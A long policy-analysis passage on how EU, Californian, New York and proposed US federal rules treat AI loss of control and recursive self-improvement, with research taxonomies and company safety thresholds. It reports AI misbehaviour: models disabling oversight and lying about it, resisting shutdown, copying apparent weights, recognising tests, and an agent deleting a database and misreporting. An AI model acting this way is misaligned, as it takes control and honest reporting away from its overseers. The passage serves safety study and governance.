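4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it set beforehand. These must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, allowing a margin for errors in the tests, the company must reduce it before it goes on developing, selling or using the model.

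The company sends its findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on sale. It normally has to update the findings for its most capable models at least every six months.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day deadline also applies if a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage. A signatory would have to report the weekend escape if the copied files included the weights, even though nobody was hurt.

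SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

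Large developers in California choose their own thresholds and decide whether their own models are safe enough to release. The state's law has no equivalent of the EU rule that a company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this kind of transparency is not enough. But outsiders can hold a large developer to its published framework, because a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law.

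New York requires almost the same frameworks and reports as California but is stricter about enforcement. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at Wiley. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also reports that a week before Hochul signed the law, President Trump signed an executive order aiming to override state AI laws, so the duties in both states could still change.

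The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would go furthest, requiring developers of systems above the same 10²⁶ threshold to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including possible nationalisation.

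Models that a company uses only internally are harder to regulate, because most safety rules apply when a product reaches customers. These models matter a great deal for RSI, since automated AI research takes place mainly inside AI companies, often with unreleased models. Under SB 53, large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a non-public summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

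The EU code covers a model's whole life, including development and internal use, but it requires a full assessment only before the model goes on the market and when circumstances change enough to undermine an earlier assessment. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months with only lighter checks. The Senate bill would ban only the release of untested systems outside the developer's custody, though developers would have to join the testing programme once they started a training run.

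### Where the texts put self-improvement

Bengio's 2025 international report lists self-improvement as one of ten "control-undermining capabilities", which in some combinations could let an AI system escape human control. The report's table calls it "AI development" and defines it as modifying itself or developing other AI systems with augmented capabilities. The other nine include deception, persuasion and self-replication. The report notes that AI development can enable other capabilities on the list. This is the main argument for worrying about RSI, since a system that is good at improving AI could acquire the abilities it lacks. The report still gives AI development one line in the table, like the rest.

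In 2026, Bengio and colleagues shortened the table to seven capabilities and left out AI development, along with hacking and general scientific research. They describe the new list as non-exhaustive, so the omission doesn't mean that they consider self-improvement harmless. Elsewhere in the report, they say that automated AI research can accelerate loss of control and could dramatically speed up AI progress before 2030. They also list it with critical infrastructure as a sensitive setting in which companies might deploy AI. They therefore seem to treat it more as something that affects how soon the danger arrives than as a tool that a system might use against its overseers.

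The EU code deals with the subject most fully. It lists 14 model capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk. One entry covers self-replication, self-improvement and a model's changes to the environment it runs in, and another covers automating AI research and development. The code's definition of loss of control gives eight possible origins of that risk, including self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". The code thus covers both a model that improves itself and a model that builds a better successor, and in both cases treats the process as a cause and loss of control as the risk.

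Because of this placement, companies must set risk tiers for loss of control but not for automated AI research. They can choose to use research ability as a measure of how close a model is to the loss-of-control tiers, or to add RSI as a further systemic risk if they think it qualifies. The code does require companies to tell the AI Office how they use each model to develop, oversee or test other models, and which AI systems they plan to use to improve that model over the next six months. European officials can therefore learn about automated research even if no loss of control has occurred.

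California's SB 53 doesn't mention self-improvement or automated AI research, and neither do New York's definitions of catastrophic risk and reportable incidents. In both states, these can come up only indirectly, when a company judges that its internal use of a model creates a catastrophic risk.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes self-improvement in its definition of artificial superintelligence. One of the definition's three characteristics is that the system could modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control. After testing, the Department of Energy would describe a list of behaviours to Congress, including "automated AI development capabilities". The bill also counts changing safety constraints without authorisation as loss of control, so that term would cover some kinds of self-modification.

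Suppose a company has its models do almost all the work of designing a successor, with managers' approval and working off switches. If the company had signed the EU code, it would have to describe this arrangement to the AI Office. In California, a large developer would have to include the arrangement in its summaries only if its catastrophic risk assessment covered it. Neither set of rules would require the company to slow down just because people were doing less and less of the research.

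### The evidence in the 2026 report

After reviewing the evidence, Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control in the strict sense but showed early signs of several of them. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. In other tests, OpenAI's o3 model produced intermediate reasoning that mentioned the possibility of being tested. This makes safety tests less informative, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one.

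The evidence that systems could keep operating despite human opposition was weaker. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In at least one experiment, however, researchers presented files to a model as its own weights, and it copied them to a new server. Agents also tended to lose track of long tasks, although the length of task they could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Loss of control would probably require a system to combine such abilities over a long period in the real world. Models that showed the behaviour in laboratories usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

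Experts disagreed about the risk, as they had in 2024. Those who call loss of control implausible argue either that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think even human extinction is plausible. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about the capabilities, behaviour and deployment of future systems. More laboratory results would not fully settle the dispute, because deployment depends on what companies and governments decide.

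One theoretical argument for concern builds on Russell's point that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The 2025 edition cites mathematical results that extend this to most possible goals, but Bengio notes that some of the main models assume, for simplicity, that all the ways a system could generalise from its training are equally likely. Real training favours some outcomes over others. The results therefore support the claim that many wrong goals would give a system a reason to resist control, but they cannot be used to estimate how often training produces such goals.

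The 2026 edition also reports that researchers find it hard to say at what point a model becomes dangerous enough to justify mandatory safeguards, and that capabilities may interact in ways they don't yet understand. Yet the EU code tells companies to set measurable tiers for loss of control, and SB 53 tells large developers to explain how they define their thresholds, which in effect leaves companies to decide where that point is.

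Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, so their conclusion about existing systems applies to the models of that time. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins has since written that incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the summer of 2026 showed companies losing control of AI systems during testing, which is loss of control in the looser sense.

### Why drafters chose the phrase

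The drafters recorded where they got the phrase "loss of control" more clearly than why they preferred it. The best-documented reason is consistency with earlier texts. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed misuse, loss of control and societal harms as risks for the meeting to discuss. Bengio and colleagues link the scope of their 2026 edition to the summit's declaration.

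The EU code's drafters say they chose their four risks partly by considering "international approaches", and they cite recital 110 of the AI Act. That recital repeats the Bletchley wording about unintended issues of control and the G7's concern about models that train other models. The drafters therefore had official language for self-improvement, and they used it to describe a cause of risk rather than one of the four risks. The Commission wrote of "loss of control over the model" in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

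Some people also worked on more than one of these texts. Bengio chaired the international report and one of the three working groups behind the EU code's safety chapter. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 report, was a vice-chair of the same working group. This overlap probably helped the phrase spread, though it doesn't prove that either man proposed it.

New York's lawmakers probably adopted California's loss-of-control clause to align the two laws, without weighing it against other terms. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to veto the bill or replace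 its whole text with California's. The compromise replaced much of the original text.

California lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that catastrophic risks could come from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The international report published eight months earlier uses the same two categories, which suggests that lawmakers borrowed them, but the findings in the law don't cite the report.

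Apart from consistency, the reasons for using "loss of control" are mostly inferred. One likely reason is that the phrase covers many causes. The eight origins in the EU code have little in common except their possible result, and a law that named only one would miss the others. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes a similar range, from an AI system quickly copying itself out of a company's computers to people gradually losing their influence over years or decades.

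EU law gives a more technical reason to name a risk by its outcome. Under the code, companies are to interpret its list of risks according to the probability and severity of harm, which is how the AI Act defines risk. They can sensibly ask how severe a loss of control would be, but the severity of self-improvement depends on what it causes, which may be loss of control, a cyberattack or better medicine.

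As at Bletchley, lawmakers can use the phrase "loss of control" without taking a position on the future of AI. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British parliament's upper house, notes that people disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk, and about the dangers of superintelligence. A lawmaker who expects neither danger can still want companies to be able to switch off their models. The Senate bill mentions superintelligence and has stalled, but most bills stall, so this is weak evidence that the subject deterred legislators.

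Loss of control also resembles terms that safety regulators already use. Aviation investigators have a category for loss of control in flight, and nuclear engineers plan for loss-of-coolant accidents. The STAMP/STPA paper is named after an accident model (STAMP) and a method of analysis (STPA) that safety engineers use for aircraft and other complex systems. Engineers using STPA map who controls what, which commands they can give and what information comes back, then look for ways a command could be missing, wrong, late or cut short. Engineers who mapped an AI agent this way might find that the only person able to stop it receives its activity log a day late. The paper shows that the term works with existing engineering methods, but not that any lawmaker chose it for that reason.

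Finally, "loss of control" suggests that somebody was supposed to be in control. This fits the American texts best, since they refer to a model's "frontier developer or user" or to its "designers or operators", and place duties on the developers. It fits the international reports less well, because they refer to control by "anyone" and so don't identify who should have had it. "Self-improvement" doesn't suggest such a person, although a law could easily name the developer who started the process.

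"Loss of control" is a broad phrase, which makes it easy to agree on but hard to apply. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* says policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of what it means.

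## Attempts to define and grade loss of control

Officials without a usable definition of loss of control may fail to recognise an early sign of serious trouble, or raise the alarm over a minor fault. After a few false alarms, people may dismiss the whole danger as speculation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, to make both mistakes less likely. They sorted events into three degrees instead of adding another definition. Three months later the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a scale of warning levels.

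### The search for a common definition

Stix and colleagues first compared the definitions that other researchers and governments use. Some tie loss of control to AI systems more intelligent than people, or to superintelligence, while Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some refer to control and others to oversight. These differ because an agent that nobody is overseeing may still stop when told to.

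Industries with a longer history of accidents were little help in defining loss of control, because they use the phrase for different things. In cybersecurity, it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. For car safety regulators it means a vehicle turning away from the driver's intended path, and for drug regulators it can mean the uncontrolled spread of a latent infection. Nuclear regulators use it both for a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, and for a missing radioactive source. Stix and colleagues add that these industries have not had to deal with a system that might itself cause the loss of control.

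They then focused on the EU code of practice and the 2025 international report, because many experts from different fields had worked on both. The EU definition applies earlier than the report's. A model that cheats to get a high score on a test arguably meets the EU definition already, since its user can't reliably direct it. No model on the market in 2025 plausibly met the international report's stricter definition.

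A few months earlier, a report for the research organisation RAND had described what this disagreement means in an emergency (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). Governments had no common framework for analysing the risk, and experts did not agree on which AI capabilities or warning signs mattered most. Companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Somani and colleagues asked governments to agree on a definition and detection criteria, and asked developers to write and practise escalation procedures.

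### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues used two criteria to separate their degrees. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm it has already set in motion. The three degrees are:

- **Deviation:** an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy and cheap to stop.
- **Bounded loss of control:** an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
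- **Strict loss of control:** an event that is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. They adjusted for inflation a figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. With the lower figure, a $500 million blackout caused by an AI system would count as bounded loss of control instead of deviation.

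Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The other eight, which included pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure, counted as bounded loss of control. The least costly of the 12 would cause about $30 billion in damage, more than 20 times the lower limit for bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues concluded that the term does not cover smaller events, and so excludes anything that AI systems had done by 2025.

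This conclusion is weaker than it looks from the numbers. People rarely write a detailed scenario about a small mishap, so a review of scenarios will mostly find disasters. Most of the 130 works also never used the phrase "loss of control", so they are poor evidence of how people use it.

Stix and colleagues also did not measure severity and persistence separately. They used economic damage to estimate severity, then used the same estimate for persistence because the scenarios contained too little information about it, so both axes of their graph show the same measurement. An AI system that causes a $10 billion crash in one minute and then obeys a stop command is severe but not persistent, and their method can't show the difference. They list such cases as a subject for further research and describe all their borders as approximate.

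### Limiting access now, and what happens later

Stix and colleagues do not base their immediate measures on what a model can do, because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities are dangerous or at what level. They recommend acting on three things that people outside the AI company can also influence:

- **Deployment context** is the task and the setting. An AI system that copies out old documents for an army poses less risk than one that helps select targets. Users should check whether a failure could spread to connected systems, and should reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.
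- **Affordances** are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Users should withhold any that the task doesn't require.
- **Permissions** are what the system may do with those means. An agent might need to read a social media site but have no reason to post on it.

Their list of high-stakes settings includes AI research, alongside critical infrastructure and the military, partly because of concern that automated research could cause an explosive rise in capability. Their scheme therefore treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of where an AI system is used. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) applies the approach to defence and intelligence agencies. It proposes using existing tests for particular missions to help decide which affordances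 and permissions to address first.

These limits also make AI systems less useful, so Stix and colleagues expect people to relax them as competition grows. They think society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a highly capable AI system has, or could obtain by itself, everything it needs to cause loss of control except a trigger. The trigger could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, an unexpected failure that has nothing to do with the system's goals. For example, when users asked early GPT models about one rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

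Solving misalignment would not be enough, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. Stix and colleagues recommend avoiding the state of vulnerability if possible. If society reaches it anyway, they recommend keeping the danger in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can affect, and emergency plans. People would have to reassess the risk whenever a system gained a new capability, permission or task.

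They consider it highly unlikely that society could live in this state without ever facing a loss of control, but they give no probabilities, and the conclusion depends on whether the risk falls over time. If the chance of a trigger were 1% every year, the chance of at least one would reach about 50% after 70 years. If better safeguards halved the annual chance each year, starting from 1%, the cumulative chance would never exceed 2%.

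### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology's report of February 2026, took their method from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts listed developments that might precede an attack, such as troop movements, and then watched for them. An item on such a list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. They drew up seven indicators with the help of a working group that included AI companies and safety researchers:

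- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or weak supervision. In one study, models learned to target the 2% of users who were susceptible and behaved normally with everyone else.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs, by stating falsehoods or leaving out important information.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.
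- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or other resources beyond those allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, like the agent that ignored the coin.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually becoming less aligned during use.

Recursive self-improvement appears under drift, as a future scenario in which AI systems change their own design or training without human involvement. Signs of it would include unlogged changes to a model. The category is a poor fit, because drift is a decline in alignment, while self-improvement is a gain in capability. As in the EU code, self-improvement is something to monitor as a step toward loss of control.

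The warning levels depend on where indications appear and how they combine:

| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, and/or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or setting; and/or behaviour that is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
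| 4, severe | Widespread real incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or AI systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale; and/or an AI system has pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects spreading through connected systems |

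The most important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says that people can still intervene and correct course at Level 3 but may start to lose that ability at Level 4.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level, but their evidence rules out the lowest two because it includes an incident in real use. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said the deletion was irreversible.

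It is unclear from the table whether one condition is enough for a level or several must hold together. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link the database incident to deception, self-preservation and scheming. The incident also involved concealment and measurable harm, so on a loose reading of the table it would put the world at Level 4, even though it was a single incident and was quickly contained.

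The Institute for Security and Technology has since applied its table more strictly. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed that summer's incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic agents at Level 2 because the agents had affected real systems and the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. One case also involved deception and manipulation, so another analyst could have used the same table to justify Level 3 or 4.

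Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to come gradually, as AI systems gain influence over economic and social decisions. A model might first withhold information, later mislead people and eventually act against their intentions, while behaving normally most of the time. This expectation comes mainly from the working group's judgement. Deception and resistance to oversight have appeared in experiments, and some similar behaviour has appeared in real use. This evidence is consistent with a gradual loss of control, but it can't show that the last steps would also be slow. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that AI systems act faster than people can respond, so at the highest levels people may have too little time to intervene after detecting a problem. The scale is therefore likely to be most useful at the lower levels.

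### Measuring the risk

Both scales depend on evidence that researchers are only beginning to collect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including China and the United States, thought researchers should work on. The contributors met in Singapore in May 2026 and included staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. They made assessing loss-of-control risk one of their priorities, but described it as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

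To make research on loss of control more empirical, Casper and Mindermann recommend separately measuring the abilities that could contribute to it. These include whether an AI system can copy itself, resist shutdown or improve its own scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. They also recommend measuring how often and why AI systems use these abilities, and defining red lines clear enough to apply. If a system shows one of these abilities in a test, that establishes only that it has the ability under those conditions, not that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

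Models that can detect tests remain an obstacle to evaluation. When Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that the evaluators could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence of alignment. The warning levels have the same problem, because a model that behaves well only under observation would produce few indications in research and more in real use, where they are harder to find.

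Casper and Mindermann also include routes that Stix and colleagues leave out. Stix and colleagues treat a malfunction as necessary for loss of control and exclude gradual human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. The Singapore document adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and that AI systems might slowly gain economic, cultural and political influence. Some existing agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. An agent doing this on its owner's instructions has not malfunctioned, but it may still become hard to stop. For automated AI research, the Singapore document calls for measures of how much of the work AI does, and for ways to notify outside authorities when a company's internal use crosses a regulatory threshold.

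For emergency planners, the cause of an incident can matter as much as its size. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which builds on Apollo's taxonomy, divides catastrophic but recoverable cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which the fault lies in the arrangements around the system. Agents might, for example, interact too fast for people to supervise them. An adversarial system may adapt to each countermeasure, so responders need progressively stronger steps. An accidental failure may end once an automatic circuit-breaker separates the systems involved, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.

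### One incident on both scales

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an agent to forecast demand. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it without permission to change orders in a supplier's system. After six hours an engineer notices, cancels the password and shuts the agent down. Correcting the orders costs $40,000.

Under Stix and colleagues' definitions, this incident is a deviation, because the damage was small and the engineer stopped the agent easily. Their graph converts damage into a score from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). The incident scores 31, and bounded loss of control begins at 62. A reader might conclude that the incident was half as serious as a national-level event, although it did only one 35,000th of the damage. The logarithmic scale fits small and enormous events on one graph, but makes the small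 ones look larger.

On the institute's scale, the agent's use of the password is an indication of unauthorised resource acquisition. Because it is an isolated incident in real use, it fits Level 2. Changing one detail at a time shows how the two scales differ:

| What happens | Degree | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| The incident as described | Deviation | 2 |
| The agent does the same in a closed test | Deviation at most | 1 |
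| Agents at several companies do the same | Deviation in each case | 3 |
| The agent also forges its log and lies to the engineer | Deviation | 2 or 4, depending on how strictly one reads the table |
| The password controls a power grid, and a blackout costs $5 billion | Bounded by cost, although the agent was easy to stop | 2 or 4, for the same reason |

The original incident is far from a catastrophe on both scales, and both sets of researchers would want to know whether it is an early sign of something worse. Stix and colleagues say that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", but that researchers still need to work out which ones.

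The three degrees grade the outcome of a single event, so the same incident at ten companies remains ten deviations unless the combined damage is very large. The warning levels grade the overall state of AI use, so repeated incidents matter even if nobody suffers serious harm. A government would find the degrees more useful for deciding whether to declare an emergency, and the levels more useful for deciding whether to tighten monitoring.

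Neither scale directly measures how long the engineer took to notice. The degree and the level would be the same if it had taken six minutes instead of six hours, although the company's oversight would have been much better.

### Whether the term covers ordinary faults

If loss of control comes in degrees, the term could be stretched to cover every software fault. Stix and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using two incidents. One is the deleted database. In the other, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option, and it made a purchase without asking. On a broad reading of the EU code, people had failed to "reliably direct" the agent in both cases. If both count as loss of control, thousands of everyday errors might too, and the term would no longer help officials recognise the serious ones.

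They reply that a deviation isn't loss of control. They point out that the literature lacks small scenarios, and that the EU code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must significantly affect the European market and be able to spread widely. A mistaken purchase meets neither condition. This legal argument is stronger than the one from the literature. They weaken the reply somewhat by introducing deviation as one of three "degrees" of loss of control and then using "loss of control" only for the other two.

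The $1.4 billion border also lets in some ordinary faults. A pure malfunction can be the trigger, so a programming error in an AI system that runs a power grid could lead to bounded loss of control if the damage were large and hard to contain. The border excludes small faults, whatever their cause. It would also exclude an agent that deliberately escaped and hid for a month without doing much damage, which many people would call a loss of control.

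The objection is stronger against the institute's indicators. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code, and count this as an indication of goal misgeneralisation. Human programmers also write insecure code, and nobody treats that as a loss of control by their employers. The deleted database is a better example, because the fake records and the false statement about recovery delayed repairs. In the institute's *Q&A*, Tkeshelashvili warns that people often dismiss such behaviour as "glitches". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count small incidents because a pattern may become visible before any single incident is serious.

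Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use "loss of control" much more broadly. They argue that earlier work, including Apollo's, describes the loss without first defining control, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose some control to AI systems far below superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time. A town whose food deliveries fail because of a bad AI forecast has lost some control over its food supply, even if the forecasting system obeys every command.

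To limit the effect of this broad definition, Chin and colleagues ask who has lost control and at what level. The town may have lost control of this week's deliveries but still be able to replace the supplier. This approach is useful for studying how people come to depend on AI, but a law that used the definition without these qualifications would cover many ordinary business failures.

The working definition of loss of control separates many of these cases more simply, by whether people tried and failed to direct, correct or stop the AI system. If a programmer finds a security flaw in AI-written code and the model fixes it when asked, the flaw is an ordinary fault. The database agent ignored an instruction not to make changes, then misled the people trying to undo them. They briefly lost control of it in the looser sense, though the damage was far too small to meet Apollo's definition.

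## Recursive self-improvement in company rules and in the warnings of 2026

While governments wrote rules about control, the leading AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) made automated AI research a separate risk category and each set thresholds for it in their safety frameworks. In 2026, Anthropic also warned the public about recursive self-improvement (RSI), let outsiders measure how much AI was speeding up its research, and told investors that it had reached its own threshold.

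### Company thresholds for AI research

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers adopted the idea of a published framework but did not treat automated research as a separate risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists faster AI research as a danger because it could make every other danger on the list, such as help with biological weapons, develop very quickly. A company that expects two years between a warning sign and a dangerous model would have only one year if the pace of research doubled.

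Another Anthropic threshold, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, comes closer to loss of control. It covers systems that could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. For now, Anthropic expects this danger mainly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

OpenAI set thresholds for "AI self-improvement" in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind set thresholds for machine-learning research in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Both companies may have changed the wording since. Anthropic issued five versions of its own policy between February and July 2026.

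| Framework | Trigger | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strengthen security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
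| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Strengthen security and review safety before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stricter security |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Log and analyse its AI development, test its models' alignment, and publish the results for outside review |

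Anthropic's doubling test is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice its baseline rate. The baseline is the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

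"Double" here means two years of progress in one. If, in a normal year, the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily achieve this, since their experiments also need computing power. An earlier version of the policy could have meant doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' output, until Anthropic (2026) clarified it in April.

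Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Two weeks before replacing the whole policy, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like.

The replacement policy changed what Anthropic commits to do at a threshold. Under the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It now says that a company that stops alone may only let less careful competitors set the pace. Its firm plans for the automated-research threshold therefore mostly involve closer monitoring. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and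 suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also planned to build internal tests that find more weaknesses in its safeguards than paid outside hackers do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of that goal, limited to safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, as completed in October.

The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as being able to show that even a leading state could not steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these alone. It promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If competitors were close behind, a doubling of the pace would therefore require Anthropic to report and monitor more, but not to slow down. OpenAI's 2025 text requires a halt, but only at roughly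 five times the 2024 pace or with a superhuman AI scientist.

### Competing definitions

The companies' triggers differ partly because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of it and related terms from 28 works, beginning with Good (1965). Tom Cunningham, an economist who works with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that most of the terms were never used again after they were coined.

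The loosest uses cover almost any help AI gives to AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a "prosaic" version in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. His "maximalist" version requires an AI system that can design its own successor autonomously. A third group of definitions, mostly from economists, concerns growth. Davidson and colleagues, whom Cunningham quotes, call growth explosive when the growth rate keeps rising.

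A company could meet one definition and fail the others. Suppose AI does 80% of a company's research and the company now progresses twice as fast as before. AI is certainly helping, but the research is not fully automated and progress is not accelerating. Another company could automate everything and progress more slowly than it did with people, because its AI scientists are cheap but mediocre. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, names three stages in between. At "adequacy", AI systems can just about keep the work going without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would hurt progress more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up progress.

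Journalists and companies often switch between the definitions without saying so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic saw signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. The same article gave Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The signs fit the loose definition, but the forecast uses the strict one, so a reader could easily take the signs as evidence that the forecast was already coming true.

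Even full automation need not produce acceleration. Let *r* be the number of times faster that each new generation of AI makes research, and *c* the number of times more research that the next equal gain takes, because the easier discoveries have already been made. Then:

time for the next generation = time for the last one × *c* ÷ *r*

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each generation doubles the speed of research, so *r* = 2. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next two take 9 months and 6.75 months. If each needs twice as much research, every generation takes 12 months. If each needs three times as much, the next two take 18 months and 27 months. AI improves AI in all three cases, but only the first leads to anything like Good's explosion. Davidson and colleagues state the same condition in general terms, as a requirement that the feedback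 overcome diminishing returns.

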